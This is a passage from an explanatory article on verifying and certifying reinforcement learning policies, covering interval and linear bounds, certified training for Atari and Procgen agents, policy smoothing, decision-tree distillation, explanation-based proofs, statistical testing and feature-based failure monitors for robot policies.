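- $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is at least $0.5 - 2e$, so $h_1$ is too.
- $x_1 - x_2$ is at least $0.5 - 2e$, so $h_2$ is too.
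- The jump logit, $2h_1 + h_2$, is therefore at least $1.5 - 6e$.

This method is called interval bound propagation. The bound stays above the wait logit when $e$ is below 0.083, which proves that the policy chooses "jump" for every image in a small square around A.

The true limit is 0.125. The bound is too cautious because $h_1$ is lowest when the right pixel is dark and $h_2$ is lowest when the right pixel is bright, and the calculation assumes both at once. Linear relaxation avoids this by keeping each unit's bound as a formula in the pixels. A ReLU never outputs less than its input, so

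$$2h_1 + h_2 \ge 2(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + (x_1 - x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2 \ge 1.5 - 4e.$$

The two effects of the right pixel now partly cancel, and the bound gives exactly 0.125. The bound is exact here only because both units stay on. If a unit's input could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the best straight line above the ReLU would equal 0.5 at an input of zero, where the real output is 0.

The overestimate in interval bounds compounds from layer to layer. Suppose a layer turns two activations $(a, b)$ into $(a + b, a - b)$, with biases large enough to keep every ReLU active. Two such layers return $(2a, 2b)$ plus constants, so an uncertainty of $e$ in each activation becomes $2e$. Interval bounds double the uncertainty at each layer, giving $4e$. After ten layers, the true uncertainty is $32e$, but interval bounds give $1{,}024e$.

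An exact answer is possible in principle by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases for every unit that could be either. Forty undecided units can require about a trillion cases, and the small game-playing network described earlier has 98,560 ReLU units. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so practical tools use loose bounds first and split cases only where necessary.

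### Atari agents trained to be provable

Such tools can fail to certify anything about an ordinary agent. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) let an attacker change each pixel of an Atari frame by up to 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale and invisible to a person. A standard DQN agent went from winning Pong 21–0 to losing 0–21, and the researchers could not certify any of its actions against such changes.

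They then trained agents with a penalty for frames where an allowed change might make another action score higher than the chosen one. They estimated the worst such change either by searching for it with an attack or by bounding its effect with linear relaxation. Both kinds of agent still scored 21 points in Pong under attack, but the share of actions that could be certified was 0% for agents trained with the search and 100% for agents trained with the bounds. A low certification rate therefore doesn't show that an agent is vulnerable, because the bounds may just be loose. To be certifiable, a network usually has to be trained with the same bounds that are later used to certify it.

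*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses interval bounds, which need less computation. Its penalty grows when the range of possible value estimates for a rejected action overlaps the range for the chosen one. It ignores overlaps between actions that are about equally good, because confusing them loses little reward. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the agent on its largest errors within the allowed image changes, giving less weight to the average error.

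The table gives the average reward without an attack and, in brackets, the share of actions in ordinary play that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel can alter:

| Game | Standard DQN | Zhang and colleagues | Oikarinen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 (0%) | 21.0 (100%) | 21.0 (89.4%) | 21.0 (98.5%) |
| Freeway | 33.9 (0%) | 30.0 (100%) | 33.2 (99.8%) | 33.3 (98.1%) |
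| BankHeist | 1,326 (0%) | 1,235 (98.4%) | 1,350 (98.1%) | 1,356 (96.9%) |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 (0%) | 44,638 (47.5%) | 44,495 (99.4%) | 49,500 (94.7%) |

The columns come from separate papers and are only roughly comparable. For example, Oikarinen and colleagues list 60.2% instead of 47.5% for Zhang and colleagues' RoadRunner agent.

The early agents lost some reward in Freeway and BankHeist, and the later ones lost almost none. Li and colleagues argue that robustness should not require any loss of reward, because a change this small almost never alters which action is best. They prove that an optimal robust policy exists if those rare exceptions are excluded.

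Robustness was more expensive in Procgen, the family of games that includes the later version of CoinRun. Oikarinen and colleagues trained IMPALA networks on 200 levels of three games and tested them on the full range of levels:

| Game | Agent | Training levels | All levels | All levels, attack of 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | Standard | 30.20 | 26.09 | 8.51 |
| Fruitbot | Robust | 28.03 | 26.08 | 25.81 |
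| CoinRun | Standard | 8.31 | 6.65 | 3.36 |
| CoinRun | Robust | 7.12 | 6.66 | 6.67 |
| Jumper | Standard | 8.69 | 4.22 | 3.15 |
| Jumper | Robust | 6.59 | 3.85 | 3.59 |

Under attack, the standard CoinRun agent earned about as much as random play in Keshari's tests. The robust agent lost reward on its training levels but not across all levels, so the lost reward may have come partly from memorisation. These results come from attacks, and the paper gives no certification rates for Procgen, so a stronger attack might still succeed. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that their attack was weak, because the robust agents sometimes scored higher under attack than without it.

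Progress since then has not clearly reached larger convolutional policies. Marzari and colleagues list several tools that can handle convolutional layers, but their comparison uses fully connected networks on tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft.

### From single actions to whole games

At a certification rate of 98.1%, an attacker might still change 38 of 2,000 decisions. A single changed move can take the game into situations that ordinary play never reached, where no actions have been certified. The certificates guarantee the total reward only if they cover every action, as in the Pong games of Zhang and colleagues, who consider such a "certified reward" impossible for most tasks.

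Bounding the reward directly requires checking every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause, and the number of sequences grows exponentially. Oikarinen and colleagues could do this only for a small test, reaching the first reward in Freeway within 80 frames. Their shortcut follows a single game in which the agent always takes the action it rates worst among those the attacker could cause. The shortcut agreed with the full calculation in most cases but was too optimistic in 3 of 40 episodes at the intermediate attack strengths, so it gives a good estimate but not a proof.

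Policy smoothing gives a guarantee for the whole game by a different method. The agent adds random noise to every frame it receives, and researchers play many games to estimate the probability $p$ that it reaches a given score. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, use a theorem that then limits the damage from any attack:

$$P(\text{score reached under attack}) \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

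Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau$ is the size of the attack, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes over the whole game. An agent that reaches the score 95% of the time is guaranteed to do so at least 74% of the time when $\tau = \sigma$, 36% when $\tau = 2\sigma$ and 9% when $\tau = 3\sigma$.

That budget is small for a video game. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by 1/255 for 1,000 frames gives $\tau \approx 10.4$. To keep even the 74% guarantee, the noise would need a standard deviation about ten times the range from black to white, so the agent could see nothing. Smoothing therefore covers much weaker disturbances than the certificates for single actions do. Wang and colleagues train agents to tolerate larger attacks and report up to twice the certified return of earlier methods.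 *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) finds that training agents to avoid risk also tends to raise the guarantee, although too much caution eventually lowers it.

Proofs about agents with memory, such as the Sokoban network and the Atari agents of Greydanus and colleagues, must also cover every memory state that some history of play could produce. Marzari and colleagues explain that nobody has a practical way to describe that set exactly, so proofs use a larger one and may fail because of memory states that can never occur.

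### Why a pixel certificate does not reach a new level

On a 64 by 64 colour frame, changing each number by at most one brightness step gives up to $3^{12{,}288}$ images, or about $10^{5{,}863}$, and a certificate for this set covers them all. But if a white ball moves by one pixel against a black background, some pixels change by 255 steps, so the next frame of the game is outside the set. Raising the limit to include that frame does not help, because every pixel could then change by 255 steps, and the set would contain every possible image, including frames that require different actions.

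A new CoinRun level differs from a known one in thousands of pixels, so a certificate for a training frame guarantees nothing about the new level. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common name "certified defense" for their kind of training because it "cannot provide any certificates on unseen data". They also warn that words such as "certified" may reassure people who don't know how narrow the guarantee is.

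The agent could compute a new certificate for each frame. Lütjens and colleagues proposed something similar in 2020, with an agent that picks the action with the highest guaranteed worst-case value. This also protects against sensor noise on new levels. But the certificate shows only that slightly different frames would lead to the same action, which may be wrong. For example, a CoinRun agent could run past the coin even if all its actions were certified.

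To rule out that failure, the set would have to consist of frames that the game can draw, such as one level with the coin in every possible place. A small enough set can be checked without bounds by running the network on every frame. A single maze on the maze solver's 25 by 25 grid has fewer than 400,000 combinations of agent and cheese positions. Because the maze solver has no memory, running it on all of them would prove exactly where it goes in that maze. Each maze would need its own check, however, and there are far too many to check them all.

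### Distilling the policy into a decision tree

One way to prove something about all situations is to replace the network with a simpler model. In 2018, Bastani and co-workers introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy. The tree plays the game, the network supplies the action it would take in each situation the tree reaches, and these examples go into the next round of training. VIPER gives more weight to examples where a wrong action would lose more reward.

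Every path through a decision tree is a short list of inequalities, such as "the ball is above the paddle and moving left", and a solver can combine these with the rules of the game. In a toy game based on Pong, Bastani and co-workers proved that their tree never loses. They also proved limits on how a tree for a variant of Atari Pong responds to small disturbances.

Both trees are small because they receive positions and speeds instead of pixels. A tree that tested single pixels would need separate branches for every place the ball could be. The proof therefore doesn't cover mistakes in locating the ball. It also doesn't apply to the original network, which may act differently from the tree that imitates it wherever the two were never compared, so the guarantee is useful only if the tree replaces the network.

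### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Circuit analysis could make it computationally feasible to prove properties of the original network. A small example is the earlier argument, which used the signs of the weights to show that brightening the left pixel never lowers the jump logit.

In 2024, Gross and co-workers tried this on small transformers, the type of network used in language models, trained to output the largest number in a short list. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, a brute-force proof must run the network on all 16.8 million possible lists. A proof that uses an explanation of how the network finds the largest number can check far fewer cases and bound the rest. Across 102 ways of constructing proofs, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave tighter guarantees.

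The main obstacle was the unexplained part of the weights. A proof must assume that the effects of this part always combine in the worst way, and these assumptions compound, much as interval bounds do. The explanation of the Sokoban network was good enough to repair its failure on a 40 by 40 board, but a proof would still have to bound everything that the unlabelled channels and irregular filters might add to a plan.

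### Heuristic explanations

Jacob Hilton, who also worked on the CoinRun study, and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center propose heuristic explanations, which use a network's weights to estimate, without certainty, how it behaves on average or how often it does something rare. These estimates treat quantities as independent unless the explanation includes a reason why they are not.

If all images are equally likely, each hidden unit in the two-pixel policy is on for half of them. Assuming that the units are independent gives an estimate that both are on for a quarter of the images, which happens to be correct. But if the game always draws the right pixel at a brightness of 0.5, both units switch on exactly when the left pixel is brighter than 0.5, so both are on half the time. The estimate of a quarter is then wrong until someone adds this fact to the explanation.

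A proof can't go wrong in this way, but it may produce no useful bound. An estimate does not have to assume that everything left unexplained combines in the worst possible way, so it could remain informative for a large network. It might also find failures too rare to appear in any practical number of test games. Another proposed use is to flag cases where a network produces a familiar output for a reason that the explanation does not include. This is close to what someone needs on a new level, where "move right" may no longer depend on the coin.

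Researchers have so far only partly applied these alternatives to convolutional policies. VIPER can imitate a convolutional policy, but its decision trees for Pong did not process pixels. Gross and co-workers used transformers, as did the center's early experiments on estimating rare outputs. Of the proofs described here, only the certificates for small pixel changes cover a convolutional game policy from the screen to the action.

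### Testing on varied levels

A developer who has no proof can test the agent on randomly drawn new levels and count its failures. If the agent fails none of $n$ levels, its true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which is 3% after 100 levels and 0.03% after 10,000. *CORE-RL* (2026) proposes turning such statistical evidence into an "Acceptance Certificate" for policies whose inner workings are unavailable, arguing that proving the absence of errors in these policies is computationally infeasible. Unlike a proof that errors are absent, the certificate would only describe how often failures occur, without identifying which levels cause them.

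The measured failure rate also depends on where the test levels come from. An agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end of the level would rarely fail on ten thousand ordinary CoinRun levels, because the coin is always at the end. A test has to vary whatever might change after deployment, so someone must think of those changes beforehand.

Some policies are designed to perform more reliably on unseen levels. One approach trains an extra network to hide irrelevant pixels before the policy receives the frame. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody knows which pixels the extra network will hide on a new screen, so this only moves the problem. Their own policy has convolutional layers followed by attention layers, which combine information from pairs of screen regions. At first, whether the policy ignores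 a pair depends only on the two regions in it, so an unfamiliar object elsewhere can't affect that choice. After training on 200 Procgen levels, the policy generally did better than the alternatives on 100 unseen ones. The restriction makes the design more plausible, but the evidence that it works still comes from testing on levels from the same generator.

Random tests can also miss failures that an opponent would find. Leela Zero is a convolutional network that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level when combined with search. It has to evaluate ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. A stone far ahead can let the group escape. Researchers found one channel that largely records whether such a stone is present. Replacing its activations in the first five layers produced about 80% of the effect of adding or removing the stone. But the website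 *Adversarial policies in Go* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that an opponent trained to exploit a different Go program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero without further training, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. It won by steering games into positions that normal opponents don't create. Knowing how the network detects an escape from a ladder did not reveal this weakness, which involved a different skill.

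### Watching internal features during play

A monitor that runs alongside the policy does not need to predict which situations will cause trouble if the trouble shows up in the network's activations. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for robot arms in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. Their policies take camera images and a written instruction, and are based on language models rather than convolutional networks.

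A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features. A feature gets a name, such as "gripper near the bowl", only if the named fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and the name must pass the same test on new episodes. The monitor then tracks how long each named feature has recently been active and how often it switches on and off. A weighted sum of these numbers gives a failure score, so each alarm comes with a list of the features that raised it. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the monitor reports that the policy chose to close the gripper too early.

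In simulation, the researchers moved and rotated objects until one policy failed 30% of its attempts. The monitor caught 99% of these failures, typically 10 steps after they began, and raised a false alarm in 3% of successful attempts. A monitor that used all the activations, without naming features, caught 95%, typically after 25 steps, with 6% false alarms, so naming the features did not make detection worse. The diagnoses were weaker, and with another policy the written explanation identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases.

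On a real robot, the main version of the monitor did not reliably beat chance. Ahmed and colleagues blame short recordings, since an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds. A better-performing variant, chosen in advance, caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove, with one false alarm. In a task of stacking two cups inside a third, it caught every failure at the second cup but none at the first, which ended before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned to judge.
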